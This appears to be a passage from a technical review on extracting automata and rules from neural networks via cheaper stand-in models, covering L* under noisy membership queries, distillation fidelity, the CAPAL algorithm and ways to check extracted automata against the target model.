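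As a second check, both models answer each unaltered input, and if their answers differ, the procedure falls back on the target for the entire explanation. Liu and colleagues calculate a cost-reduction ratio, which is the cost of explaining everything with the target divided by the combined cost of the stand-in's explanations, the fallbacks and the screening. A ratio of 10 means a saving of 90%. The next table converts their ratios for LIME explanations of GPT-4o into savings.

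| Task | Average stand-in, paid per call | Best stand-in, paid per call | Best stand-in, run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 88.6% | 90.3% | 92.9% |
| Exam questions | 70.7% | 79.3% | 82.2% |
| Factual questions | 82.5% | 86.5% | 90.5% |

Liu and colleagues report a saving of up to 88% across the tasks for GPT-4o, which is close to the average of the last column. The saving was smallest for exam questions, probably because small models choose different answers more often and so cause more fallbacks. It is also smaller when the target is already cheap. For GPT-4o mini, stand-ins paid per call saved between 45% and 73% on average.

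Explanations from two mid-sized stand-ins, Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B, reached over 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own. A larger stand-in was not always better. On the sentiment task, LIME explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B predicted 89.3% of GPT-4o's answers to altered sentences, compared with 81.1% for those from Llama 3.1 70B.

An explanation can fit the stand-in almost perfectly and still be wrong about the target, as happened with the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Its explanations predicted its own answers 98.8% of the time, the highest such figure among the Qwen models, but they predicted only 26.4% of GPT-4o's, which is worse than guessing at random between positive and negative. The small model may have given nearly every sentence the same label, which would make it easy to explain but useless as a stand-in.

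The explanations that passed screening were also useful in practice. In one test, Liu and colleagues added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompt until its accuracy on the sentiment task fell below 80%. They then used a stand-in's explanations to identify harmful examples and removed them, which raised accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% with random removal.

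### From feature attributions to rules and automata

These savings would carry over to extraction only under stricter conditions. A feature attribution describes a model's behaviour near one input, but rules and automata describe it on every input, so the stand-in has to agree with the target on whatever strings the learner queries.

Errors also matter more in L* than in LIME. LIME fits its weights to 1,000 answers at once, so a few wrong ones change the scores only slightly, whereas one wrong table entry in L* can add a false state. A stand-in that reaches 90% of the target's fidelity may be good enough for ranking the words in a sentence, but if it were wrong on 10% of 200,000 membership queries, the L* table would contain up to 20,000 false answers.

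The fallback is harder to apply to membership queries. In the study by Liu and colleagues, one call to the target decides whether the stand-in can answer the next 1,000 queries, but checking the stand-in's answer to a membership query takes the same call that the stand-in was meant to save. One alternative is to send a query to the target only when the stand-in gives "accept" and "reject" similar probabilities. This would catch errors on borderline strings but not confident errors on unfamiliar ones.

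Checking whether the stand-in is good enough for the task as a whole is easier to adapt to extraction. One can run the learner with the stand-in answering, save the learner's queries, and send a random sample of them to the target. Comparing the answers estimates how often the two models agree on the strings the learner queries.

Liu and colleagues expect small and large models to agree less on tasks that need extreme reasoning, such as complex symbolic logic. This is a particular concern when extracting automata, because deciding whether a string belongs to a formal language is a symbolic task. Their procedure would fall back more often and so save less.

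### Distillation followed by extraction

Few published studies test distillation followed by rule or automaton extraction. The most direct test is in *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024). They used a recurrent student to get the hidden states that the guided search needs and a transformer lacks, not to save money.

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT-type transformers on 16 regular languages, using roughly a thousand strings for each, about half of them in the language. They then trained an RNN to give the same classifications as the transformer and to match, in its final hidden state, the vector from which the transformer makes its classification. They also copied the transformer's classification layer into the RNN. Finally, they ran L* on the RNN to get a DFA. The table gives the share of strings on which each pair agrees.

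| Language | Transformer and true language | Student and transformer | DFA and transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight languages learned perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Brackets nested up to two deep | 98.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Brackets nested up to four deep | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.2% | 90.0% | 97.3% |
| Tomita 5 | 53.1% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| Tomita 6 | 50.2% | 52.9% | 76.0% |
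| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 47.8% | 65.3% | 69.1% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 5 | 51.4% | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| Parity | 50.1% | 49.9% | 99.6% |

The eight perfect results are the weakest evidence on whether a student can stand in for the transformer. When the transformer makes no errors, its labels are the true ones, so a student trained on the language itself could have produced the same DFA. The languages the transformer learned badly are a better test, and on those the student often failed to imitate it.

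The parity result is odd. The DFA agrees with the transformer on 99.6% of strings, but the student it came from agrees with the transformer on only 49.9%. Since every answer is yes or no, the DFA and the student can agree on only about half of the strings, so the DFA does not describe the student. One possible explanation is that the transformer gave almost every string the same answer. It would then score about 50% on balanced data, and a single-state DFA would match it almost perfectly.

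The same possibility makes the middling scores hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues regard agreement well above 50% as evidence that the DFA has captured patterns in the transformer. But if the transformer rejected 76% of the strings, an automaton that rejects everything would agree with it on 76% of them. Comparing each DFA with the best constant answer would show how much the DFA has captured.

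The DFAs for Tomita 3 and for divisibility by 3 had around 30 states, although fewer than ten would suffice. Zhang and colleagues take the extra states as evidence that transformers memorise sequences instead of learning the underlying pattern. For divisibility by 3, however, the student disagreed with the transformer on more than a third of the strings, so some of the extra states may come from the student. The transformer labelled the training strings but was not used in the extraction, so the procedure could not show which states came from the transformer and which from the student.

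Zhang and colleagues' student learns from the transformer's internal vectors as well as its answers, although they describe the transformer as a black box. Without the vectors, agreement between the DFA and the transformer fell from 97.3% to 92.6% for Tomita 3, from 95.4% to 89.7% for the deeper brackets, and from 76.0% to 51.0% for Tomita 6. Stand-ins would save the most money for people who can reach the target only through a public interface, but their results will probably be closer to the lower figures.

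*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* rewrites attention exactly as an RNN. This would avoid the student's errors because it involves no training, but it is not meant to reduce the compute each query takes.

More often, researchers train the readable description directly on the target's answers, without a student. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) samples random inputs, has the target label them and fits a decision tree, much as TREPAN did. *RuDi* (2022) distils models of behaviour sequences into rules with at most four conditions, whereas the longest rule from a competing method had 40 conditions. *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach* extracts WFAs from recurrent networks on 62 data sets, using only the networks' outputs.

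Training the extracted rules or automaton directly on the target's answers avoids the error that a student model adds when it imitates the target imperfectly. A separate student is useful mainly when the learner must choose each query based on earlier answers and needs far more answers than the query budget allows, or when it needs hidden states that the target lacks.

### Agreement on ordinary inputs

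Even with plenty of data, a student may not match its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave students the same architecture as their teachers, so a perfect match was possible. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of the test images when trained with up to about 700,000 extra images. For a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, extra images improved agreement only modestly, and it stayed far below 99%.

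Stanton and colleagues found similar gaps with other architectures, a larger image collection and film reviews. They identified two causes. The training inputs may not distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one, and training may fail to find a faithful student even when the data would allow it. In the second case, the student disagrees with the teacher even on the training inputs.

They also point out that accuracy can inflate agreement. Two independently trained models that are 75% and 95% accurate must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even though neither has learned from the other. To measure what a student has learned from its teacher, they suggest comparing it with a student trained in the same way by a different teacher. If both students agree with the first teacher equally often, the agreement comes from general accuracy.

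A learner makes this problem worse, because joining access words and test words can produce strings that no user would type and no training set contains. Research on model copying distinguishes copies that match the teacher on natural inputs from copies that match it even on inputs designed to mislead, a distinction that *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) attributes to Jagielski and colleagues. Extraction needs something closer to the second kind.

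Suppose the target accepts only strings with an even number of a's, and none of the student's training strings has more than two. The student could learn to accept every string except those with exactly one a. It would then agree with the target on all its training strings and on any test strings with at most two a's, but it would wrongly accept strings with three.

The five membership queries from the earlier L* example contain at most two a's, so the student answers them correctly and the learner proposes the correct two-state automaton. If the target labels the test inputs for the equivalence query, no counterexample exists, so the learner stops with this automaton. If the student labels them, the string aaa appears to be a counterexample, because the student accepts it and the hypothesis rejects it. The learner then replaces the correct automaton with a three-state one that describes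 the student.

Real models can disagree in a similar way. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that models with nearly identical performance often rely on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. A student could match the email network on all its training and test strings and still reject "25.net". Extraction from the student would then miss the kind of unnoticed error that Weiss and colleagues used extraction to find.

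Training the student on the learner's own queries can reduce the problem. After a first run, the target labels a sample of the strings the learner asked about, the student trains on them, and the learner starts again. Each round brings the training inputs closer to the strings the learner asks about, but requires more calls to the target. Experiments by Stanton and colleagues suggest that this should help but may not eliminate the student's disagreements with the target.

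### Whether falling prices remove the need

If models become cheap enough, sending every query to the target might be simpler. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

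How quickly costs fall depends on the task and on how long models have been able to reach a given score. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold a year on another.

These figures track the price of a level of performance rather than the price of a particular model, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* also notes. In the science example, a newer model can match o3's score for much less money, but this doesn't show that o3 itself became cheaper to query. For someone extracting rules from o3, Luna is only another possible stand-in, and it may get different questions right than o3 does.

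A cheaper stand-in saves little once real calls make up most of the bill. In the $120 example, a 13-fold fall in the stand-in's price would save about $18. The same fall in the target's price would save much more, whether the provider lowers it or the analyst can choose a cheaper target. Direct extraction with 200,000 queries would then cost about $154 instead of $2,000, and few people would accept a stand-in's errors to save part of that $154. Extracting the 952-state automaton, which took L* about 4.4 million queries, would cost about $3,400 instead of $43,700, so a stand-in could still be worthwhile.

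## How wrong answers change the extracted automaton

L* treats every entry in its table as correct. The automaton it extracts can therefore be wrong on half of all strings, even when the answers come from a stand-in that agrees with the target on 99% of strings or from a rewrite rule that holds on nearly all of them.

### What one wrong answer does

In the earlier example of a false prefix-closure rule, the target accepted strings with an even number of a's. The filter wrongly rejected aa, so the learner proposed an automaton that accepts only strings with no a's. A simulator that is wrong only about aa causes the same error. The row for aa matches the row for a instead of the row for ε, and the resulting hypothesis misclassifies about half of all long strings.

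A correct counterexample does not necessarily undo the effect of a wrong answer. Suppose the target labels the test strings, and the learner receives the counterexample aab, which the target accepts. The learner compares aab with ab, which the target rejects, and correctly infers that aa and a lead to different states. But it still has the false answer for aa, so it adds a third state for aa and marks it as rejecting. The new hypothesis rejects every string that has an even number of a's and ends in a, such as baa or aaaa, so the simulator's error on one string makes the hypothesis wrong about a quarter of all long strings.

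If the simulator labels the test strings too, no test can reveal the mistake. The learner then works towards the smallest automaton for the simulator's language, which contains every string with an even number of a's except aa. That automaton has five states, three more than the target needs.

One wrong answer can also lead to others. If a wrong entry makes a row differ from every access word's row, the learner adds a state and has to fill in a row for each one-letter extension of the new access word. The same simulator supplies those entries, so some of them may also be wrong.

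Even a low error rate can therefore be too high. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a table of 500 entries contains five errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. For a 95% chance of an error-free table, the simulator could be wrong only about once in 10,000 answers. For the same chance of no errors across the 226,043 queries that L* needed for Fica and Otop's 208-state automaton, it could be wrong only about once in 4.4 million.

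The strings that a learner asks about may also be harder than average. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) describe Lang and Baum's attempt to learn to recognise handwritten digits by asking people membership queries. The algorithm typically asked about a blur midway between two digits, such as a 5 and a 7, and people's answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed.

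### Fresh and persistent noise

If people change their minds about the same blur, their errors are fresh noise, meaning that each repetition of a query has its own chance of a wrong answer. Angluin and colleagues describe Sakakibara's remedy, which is to repeat each query and take the most common answer. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of 15 answers is wrong about once in 30,000 queries. A table of 500 entries then has a 98% chance of being error-free, but filling it takes 7,500 calls instead of 500.

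Fresh noise is also easy to detect, because repeating a query sometimes gives a different answer. Standard learners cannot recover from such a conflict. *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry et al., 2023) proposes a framework that stores observations in a separate tree, so that any existing learner can continue when new answers contradict old ones. In tests on more than 30 realistic targets in over 18,000 scenarios, the framework handled noise and targets that change during learning better than existing methods.

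Persistent noise is error that recurs every time a query is repeated, so repeating the query can't reveal or remove it. All of a deterministic simulator's errors are persistent, because it always gives the same answer to the same query. Examples of such simulators are a filter that deduces answers from rules and a stand-in network that always returns its most probable answer. A cache also makes errors persistent when they would otherwise vary between repeats, because it keeps returning the first answer.

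A simulator that samples its answers at random can also make persistent errors. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, asked the language model GPT-4o-mini whether binary numbers were divisible by 3, repeating the question 30 times for each number. For several numbers, it was wrong more than half the time. In such cases, taking a majority vote over more samples makes the wrong answer more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time on some query, the majority of 101 samples is right only about 2% of the time.

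A learner can get around persistent gaps and errors by asking different queries that bear on the same fact. Angluin and Slonim did this in *Randomly Fallible Teachers* for an oracle that answers "I don't know" to a random share of queries, always the same ones. Their learner looks for monotone DNF formulas, which accept an input if at least one of several groups of variables is entirely true. To find such a group, it starts from an accepted input and switches variables off one at a time as long as the oracle keeps accepting. An "I don't know" could end this process too soon, so the learner also tries switching off several variables at once. If it tries up to two at a time and half of all queries go unanswered, the chance that it stops with more than two variables still to remove is at most about 3%.

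Wrong answers are harder to handle than missing ones because the learner cannot tell which answers are wrong. Angluin and colleagues proved that DFAs remain learnable in polynomial time even if an adversary chooses which strings get wrong answers. The proof assumes correct answers to equivalence queries, and the time bound grows with the number and length of the strings with wrong answers. The proof works because a regular language with finitely many exceptions is still regular, as the five-state automaton for the language without aa illustrates. Their algorithm, LearnAnyWay, corrects a wrong stored answer when an equivalence query returns the same string as a counterexample.

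### How much noise the learner removes

Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, measured what happens when a learner does not account for wrong answers. They generated random DFAs, most with 20 to 60 states, added noise to each, and ran Kearns and Vazirani's version of L* on the resulting noisy device. The device stored its answer to each string, so repeating a query gave the same answer. For equivalence queries, they used random tests with ε = δ = 0.005, on strings averaging 99 letters. After at most 250 rounds, they estimated how often the learned automaton disagreed with the original DFA and with the noisy device.

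The simplest kind of noise reverses the classification of each string with a fixed probability.

| Classifications reversed | Learned automaton differs from original DFA | Learned automaton differs from noisy device |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 13.3% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.57% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% | 0.174% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.103% |

With 1% noise, the learned automaton disagreed with the original more than twelve times as often as the noisy device did. With 0.1% noise, it disagreed about one-sixteenth as often as the device did, so the learner had removed most of the errors. The learner went from amplifying noise to removing it somewhere between 0.25% and 0.15% noise. The exact threshold probably depends on the size of the automata and the limit on rounds.

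Even at 0.1% noise, the learner rarely stopped on its own. By the fortieth round, the sample-size formula gives about 6,700 test strings, and the device would misclassify about seven of them. The correct automaton would therefore almost always fail the test, and the learner would add states to account for the errors. In a separate set of runs, the final automata had an average of 67 states with 0.1% noise and 183 with 1%.

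Ye and colleagues reduced this growth by saving the hypothesis every ten rounds and returning the earliest one that almost agreed with the last. With 0.1% noise, this cut the average size from 67 states to 45 without reducing accuracy. With 1% noise, it removed less than one state on average.

A second kind of noise, which changes individual letters of a string before the DFA classifies it, gave similar results. When the changes affected between 0.05% and 0.1% of classifications, the learned automaton was about 40 times closer to the original than the noisy device was. When they affected between 0.5% and 2.5%, the learned automaton was about six times further from the original than the noisy device was.

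The learner failed when the noise came from a counter. The noisy device kept a running total, adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each letter. It accepted every string that the original DFA accepted, and also any string whose total ended at zero or below. At every level of this noise, the learned automaton was further from the original than the noisy device was. In the mildest cases, the counter changed only 0.025% of classifications, a tenth of the level at which the learner began to cope with random reversals. The learned automaton still differed from the original on 0.035% of strings, but from the noisy device on only 0.021%, so it had learned some of the counter's behaviour.

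Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the noise. Independent random reversals follow no rule that a learner could pick up. The researchers prove that, with probability 1, no computer program can list the resulting language, because any particular language has zero probability of being the result and there are only countably many programs. But the counter follows a simple rule, and a finite automaton can imitate a counter up to some limit.

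The fourth device modelled a procedure, such as a hospital's, in which a certain opening sequence of steps always leads to failure. When a string began with that sequence, the device accepted it half the time, at random. The learned automata were slightly closer to a DFA that rejects all such strings than to one that accepts them all. The distance to the DFA that accepts them was 18% to 31% greater on average.

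When a simulator makes a few scattered errors, a learner that smooths them out gives a better description of the target. But the learner also smooths out scattered mistakes that the target itself makes, so the description leaves them out. This may be one reason Zuurmond's extractions mostly missed the network's own mistakes.

### Language models in place of a person

Several researchers have used language models to answer membership queries. In their work, the language model stands in for a person or a written specification and is not itself the target. The learner is trying to find the automaton that the person has in mind, so the model makes an error whenever it departs from the specification. In extraction, the trained target corresponds to the specification, and a stand-in that needs fewer resources to query corresponds to the language model.

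Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L*LM*, used the language model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to help specify a task for a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot had to reach a yellow recharging tile, avoid red lava and, if it touched blue water, dry off on a green tile before recharging. The learner had a description of these rules and two demonstrations, and it queried the model on whether particular colour sequences were acceptable. The model could write out reasoning first, but its reply had to end in "yes", "no" or, in some runs, "unsure".

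Letting the model answer "unsure" improved the results. Without that option, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure but gave a definite answer anyway. The learned automaton then contained features that neither the description nor the examples supported. In a transcript included in the paper, the model also tends to check only one of the three rules before answering, which is reliable only when that rule alone determines the answer.

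Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compared L* with a learner that uses a logical solver. L* cannot leave a table entry blank, so they converted each "unsure" to "no". The solver-based learner found two small automata that both fit the known examples, then queried a string on which they differed. If the model answered "unsure", the learner discarded the answer and queried another string. The solver-based learner did at least as well as L* in every setting, which the researchers attribute to the choice of queries. L* queries many strings to fill in its table, and each query is another chance for a wrong answer. A learner that queries only strings that separate plausible automata needs fewer answers. However, the researchers tested only one task, and they reported graphs of how compactly each automaton accounted for the demonstrations, without success rates.

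Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez formally defined this kind of oracle in an earlier paper, *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning* (2024). A probabilistic minimally adequate teacher may answer a membership query wrongly, and it repeats the error if the query is repeated, but it always answers equivalence queries correctly. They argue that assuming correct equivalence answers is realistic when the hypothesis can be tested directly on software or in a simulation.

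One study compared two learners, L* and TTT, on 28 textbook exercises, each of which describes a regular language in words. It included TTT because every query is a chance for an error and TTT is designed to ask fewer queries. When all the answers were correct, TTT needed 925 membership queries and L* needed 6,393. When a language model answered, TTT solved slightly more exercises than L* with every type of prompt, but neither solved more than 16. Correct counterexamples were not enough to ensure a solution, because they contradicted false answers that the learners had already stored.

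LearnAnyWay can correct the stored answer for a string only if the oracle returns that exact string, which may take a long time. Longer counterexamples also lead to more membership queries and therefore more errors. Chen and colleagues therefore added a repair step. When the learner cannot accommodate a counterexample, a second algorithm fits an automaton to a sample of the stored answers and counterexamples, and the learner changes its stored answers to match that automaton. With counterexamples limited to length 5, this version solved every exercise, compared with 83% for LearnAnyWay alone.

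### Comparing prefixes over many suffixes

The 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues introduces CAPAL, which tolerates persistent errors. L* treats two prefixes as leading to different states as soon as their rows differ in a single entry. CAPAL instead compares the prefixes over many suffixes and tests whether they disagree more often than errors alone would explain.

Let η be the probability that an answer is wrong, and suppose that errors are independent. If two prefixes u and v lead to the same state, the correct answers for ue and ve are the same for every suffix e. The recorded answers differ only if exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2η(1 − η). Chen and colleagues call this the noise floor. For η = 0.1 it is 0.18, so the recorded answers for two prefixes that lead to the same state will differ on 18% of suffixes.

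Now suppose that u and v lead to different states, and that the correct answers differ on a fraction q of suffixes. On these suffixes, the recorded answers also differ unless exactly one is wrong, so they differ 82% of the time. On the rest, they differ 18% of the time. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.82q + 0.18(1 − q), or 0.18 + 0.64q. When q is 0.5, this is 50%, which is easy to distinguish from the 18% expected when q is 0. When q is 0.1, it is 24.4%, which is much harder to distinguish from 18%.

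A sample of m suffixes will not match these percentages exactly, so CAPAL adds a tolerance to the noise floor. The tolerance comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from its expected value:

τ = √(ln(2/α) / 2m).

Here α is the acceptable probability of wrongly separating two prefixes that lead to the same state. For 50 suffixes and α = 0.05, τ is about 0.19, so CAPAL separates two prefixes if they disagree on more than 37% of the suffixes, or at least 19 of the 50. Prefixes that lead to the same state disagree on nine on average and very rarely reach 19. Prefixes that truly differ on half of the suffixes disagree on 25 on average and fall short of 19 only about 3% of the time. For prefixes that truly differ on a tenth of the suffixes, CAPAL needs more than 450 suffixes before the threshold falls below the expected disagreement.

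CAPAL also puts an upper limit on the tolerance, which can undermine the guarantee when there are few suffixes. In the paper's worked example, the error rate is 10%, the first comparisons use eight suffixes, and the threshold is 30%. Two prefixes that lead to the same state would disagree on three or more of the eight suffixes about 16% of the time, and CAPAL would then wrongly separate them.

The rest of the algorithm follows L*, with three changes:

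- **Estimating the error rate.** CAPAL estimates η from a small number of queries, reusing stored answers where it can. It is safer to estimate too high than too low, because an underestimate lowers the threshold and creates false states. An overestimate can hide real differences between states until a counterexample reveals them.
- **Choosing suffixes.** A discrimination tree records which suffix separates which states. Each branching point holds a suffix, and each leaf holds a group of prefixes that CAPAL has assigned to the same state. If two prefixes in one group lead to different states after the same letter, CAPAL looks up the suffix that separates those states and adds the letter in front of it. This gives a suffix that separates the two prefixes. For n states, the tree needs at most n − 1 suffixes.
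- **Trusting counterexamples.** The label of a counterexample overrides the stored answers when CAPAL decides whether a state accepts. If the counterexample shows no fault in the transitions, CAPAL assumes that only the state's label was wrong and adds no suffixes the first time.

The worked example uses the language of strings with an even number of a's. The membership oracle wrongly accepts the string a. The same-state test still separates ε from a, so the first hypothesis has the right two states and transitions, but both states are accepting. The equivalence oracle returns a as a counterexample, CAPAL corrects the label, and the second hypothesis is correct.

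### Measured accuracy and savings

Chen and colleagues tested CAPAL with GPT-4o as the membership oracle and a perfect equivalence oracle. The table shows the share of answers that were wrong and the share of automata each learner got exactly right.

| How GPT-4o answered | Wrong answers | L* | TTT | LearnAnyWay | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 25.0% |
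| After reasoning step by step | 6.8% | 39.3% | 42.9% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| After reasoning and a second check | 4.4% | 42.9% | 46.4% | 71.4% | 67.9% |
| After reasoning, with similar solved examples | 4.7% | 53.6% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 82.1% |
| By writing a program | 1.3% | 67.8% | 75.0% | 78.6% | 92.8% |

CAPAL was the most accurate in four of the five rows, but the differences are based on few cases. The paper describes a collection of 200 automata, yet every percentage for the learners is a multiple of 1/28, and most of the L* and TTT figures are identical to those from the 28 exercises in the 2024 paper. If the table covers only those exercises, the gap between 82.1% and 71.4% is three automata. The paper also does not compare CAPAL with the 2024 repair method, which solved all 28 under somewhat different conditions.

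With the three prompts that asked for reasoning, CAPAL made 41% to 44% fewer calls to the language model than LearnAnyWay, about 30 per automaton instead of 52. When GPT-4o answered directly, CAPAL made only 5% fewer. Thirty calls are too few to compare many pairs of prefixes over 50 suffixes each, so much of CAPAL's success in these tests may come from how it uses correct counterexamples.

The method in the last row of the table was the most accurate and used the fewest model calls. GPT-4o read the description once and wrote a program that classified strings, and the program then answered every membership query. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had rejected this approach because running generated code is a security risk and because the model may invent parts of a task that the description leaves out. The second objection is weaker for textbook exercises, which define their languages completely,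 than for a task like the robot's, where the description may omit a rule.

Chen and colleagues also ran CAPAL with artificial random errors at rates up to 20%. As the error rate rose, CAPAL needed fewer membership queries than LearnAnyWay. Above about 18%, however, ignoring membership queries and learning from counterexamples alone was more efficient.

### Perfect equivalence answers and unsystematic errors

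CAPAL's guarantee depends on a perfect equivalence oracle. If that oracle accepts a hypothesis, the hypothesis is correct, even if the membership oracle made mistakes. Without a perfect equivalence oracle, CAPAL can stop with a wrong automaton, just as L* can.

Chen and colleagues tested a weaker oracle that missed counterexamples up to 10% of the time. CAPAL was then usually right in 80% to 95% of runs. At a 10% miss rate, the probability of four independent misses is one in 10,000, and accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they asked the oracle four times and accepted the hypothesis only if it never found a counterexample.

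This remedy works less well for the equivalence tests available in extraction. A deterministic search that misses a counterexample once will miss it every time. Random tests are independent, but repeating them helps little when disagreements are rare. If the hypothesis and the target disagree on 0.01% of strings, there is a 67% chance that four tests of 1,000 random strings each will all fail to find a counterexample.

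The same-state test also assumes that errors on different strings are unrelated. Suppose the target accepts strings with an even number of a's, and a stand-in gives the wrong answer for every string that begins with bbb. Its error rate on long random strings is 12.5%, for which the noise floor is about 22%. The prefixes ε and bbb lead to the same state in the target. The stand-in is wrong about bbb followed by any suffix, but wrong about the suffix alone only if it begins with bbb. The two prefixes therefore appear to disagree on 87.5% of suffixes. CAPAL will separate them, and comparing more suffixes will make this false result look more certain.

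## Checking whether the result describes the model or the simulator

Random errors in a simulator's answers are often visible in the result. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the automata kept growing as the learner added states to account for the noise. A systematic error can instead produce a small automaton that matches the simulator perfectly but is a poor description of the target model.

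Suppose the target accepts strings with an even number of a's, and a student model trains only on strings with at most one a. The student could learn to accept only strings without a's, which fits all its training data. If the student both answers the queries and labels the test strings, L* stops with a two-state automaton that agrees with the student on every string. The correct automaton also has two states, so the error can't be detected from the number of states.

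Reading the automaton may not help either. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations of AI models. They point out that when an explanation looks odd, people cannot tell with confidence whether the fault lies in the model or in the explanation method. A simulator is a third possible source of the fault. Every separate state in the automata that Weiss and colleagues extracted is justified by a concrete input to the network, but a state in an automaton built from simulated answers may result only from the simulator's mistakes.

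### Adding up the disagreements

Let h be the extracted description, s the simulator and t the target. On any fixed distribution of inputs,

P(h ≠ t) ≤ P(h ≠ s) + P(s ≠ t).

If h and t classify an input differently, s cannot agree with both, so every input counted on the left is counted at least once on the right. The bound can overestimate the disagreement. In the liver-cancer experiment, where s was the network and h and t were the two sets of rules, the bound was 11.8%, but the two sets disagreed on only 9.2% of inputs.

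A learner that queries only the simulator can reduce only the first term on the right. If it reduces that term to zero, the description disagrees with the target exactly as often as the simulator does. More generally, P(h ≠ t) is at least P(s ≠ t) − P(h ≠ s). If the description matches the simulator on 99% of inputs and the simulator is wrong on 20% of them, the description is wrong on between 19% and 21%. The 99% figure would be the same if the simulator were wrong on half of all inputs, so we can't use it to judge how well the description fits the target without also measuring the second term, which requires real calls to the target.

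### The same error on different inputs

The inequality holds only if all three probabilities refer to the same distribution. The student example shows how much the distribution can matter. Suppose each string has n letters, and each letter is independently an a with probability p. The target accepts a string with probability (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/2, and the student accepts it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The target accepts everything the student accepts, so they disagree with probability equal to the difference between these two values.

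If each letter in a ten-letter string has a 5% chance of being an a, the probability of an even number of a's is 0.6743 and the probability of no a's is 0.5987, which gives a disagreement of about 7.6%. If a and b are equally likely, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001.

| Letters per string | Share of a's | Strings on which student and target disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 5% | 7.6% |
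| 10 | 50% | 49.9% |
| 100 | 5% | 49.4% |

Every row uses the same student. Its error on short strings with few a's does not predict its error on uniform strings, or on longer strings with the same share of a's. The strings that L* queries follow a different distribution from all of these.

### Checking counterexamples

The check that needs the fewest calls is to run each counterexample once on the target model. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) includes this check in a method for finding errors in RNNs. The method uses L* to learn an automaton from the network and compares each hypothesis with a specification. One example of a specification is that a network that recognises XML documents should never accept one in which an opening tag has no later closing tag.

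If the hypothesis accepts a string that the specification forbids, the method runs the RNN on that string. If the RNN accepts it too, the string is a real error of the network. If the RNN rejects it, the hypothesis is wrong, and the learner receives the string as a counterexample. This method found errors faster than random testing or than extracting a complete automaton first. Loops in the hypothesis often suggested families of further errors, though each string in a family is only a predicted error until the RNN has classified it.

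Engineers use a similar procedure for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. According to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), some of these systems take hours to simulate, so one earlier method searches for failures on a faster surrogate. It then tests each failure on the original system and refines the surrogate to remove those that don't occur there.

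This check can reveal an error only if the search finds a counterexample. The student and the automaton extracted from it agree on every string, so comparing them produces no string to test on the target. Similarly, when a hypothesis satisfies a specification, there is no counterexample to confirm. In that case, Khmelnitsky and colleagues compare the hypothesis with the network on random strings, so the answer "property satisfied" is only as reliable as that comparison.

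### Asking the target about the evidence again

A second check is to query the target on the strings used to produce the result. The automaton extracted from the student was built from five table entries, for ε, a, b, aa and ab. The target agrees with the student on four of them but accepts aa, which the student rejects, so five calls to the target are enough to reveal the error.

Checking every entry in a large table against the real model would use up the queries that the simulator saved. Checking a random sample takes fewer queries, but it can only bound the share of entries that are wrong. If 100 of 100,000 entries are wrong, a sample of 300 will miss all of them about 74% of the time, and the previous section showed how much damage even one wrong entry can do.

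It is better to start with the entries that separate the states, which a discrimination tree like CAPAL's records. For an automaton with 208 states, checking every access word against the suffixes on its path takes between about 1,600 and 21,700 calls, depending on the shape of the tree. L* needed 226,043 queries for Fica and Otop's automaton of that size. If the target's answers match all these entries, the 208 access words lead to different states, so any automaton for the target must have at least 208 states. The property Weiss and colleagues described then holds for the target too.

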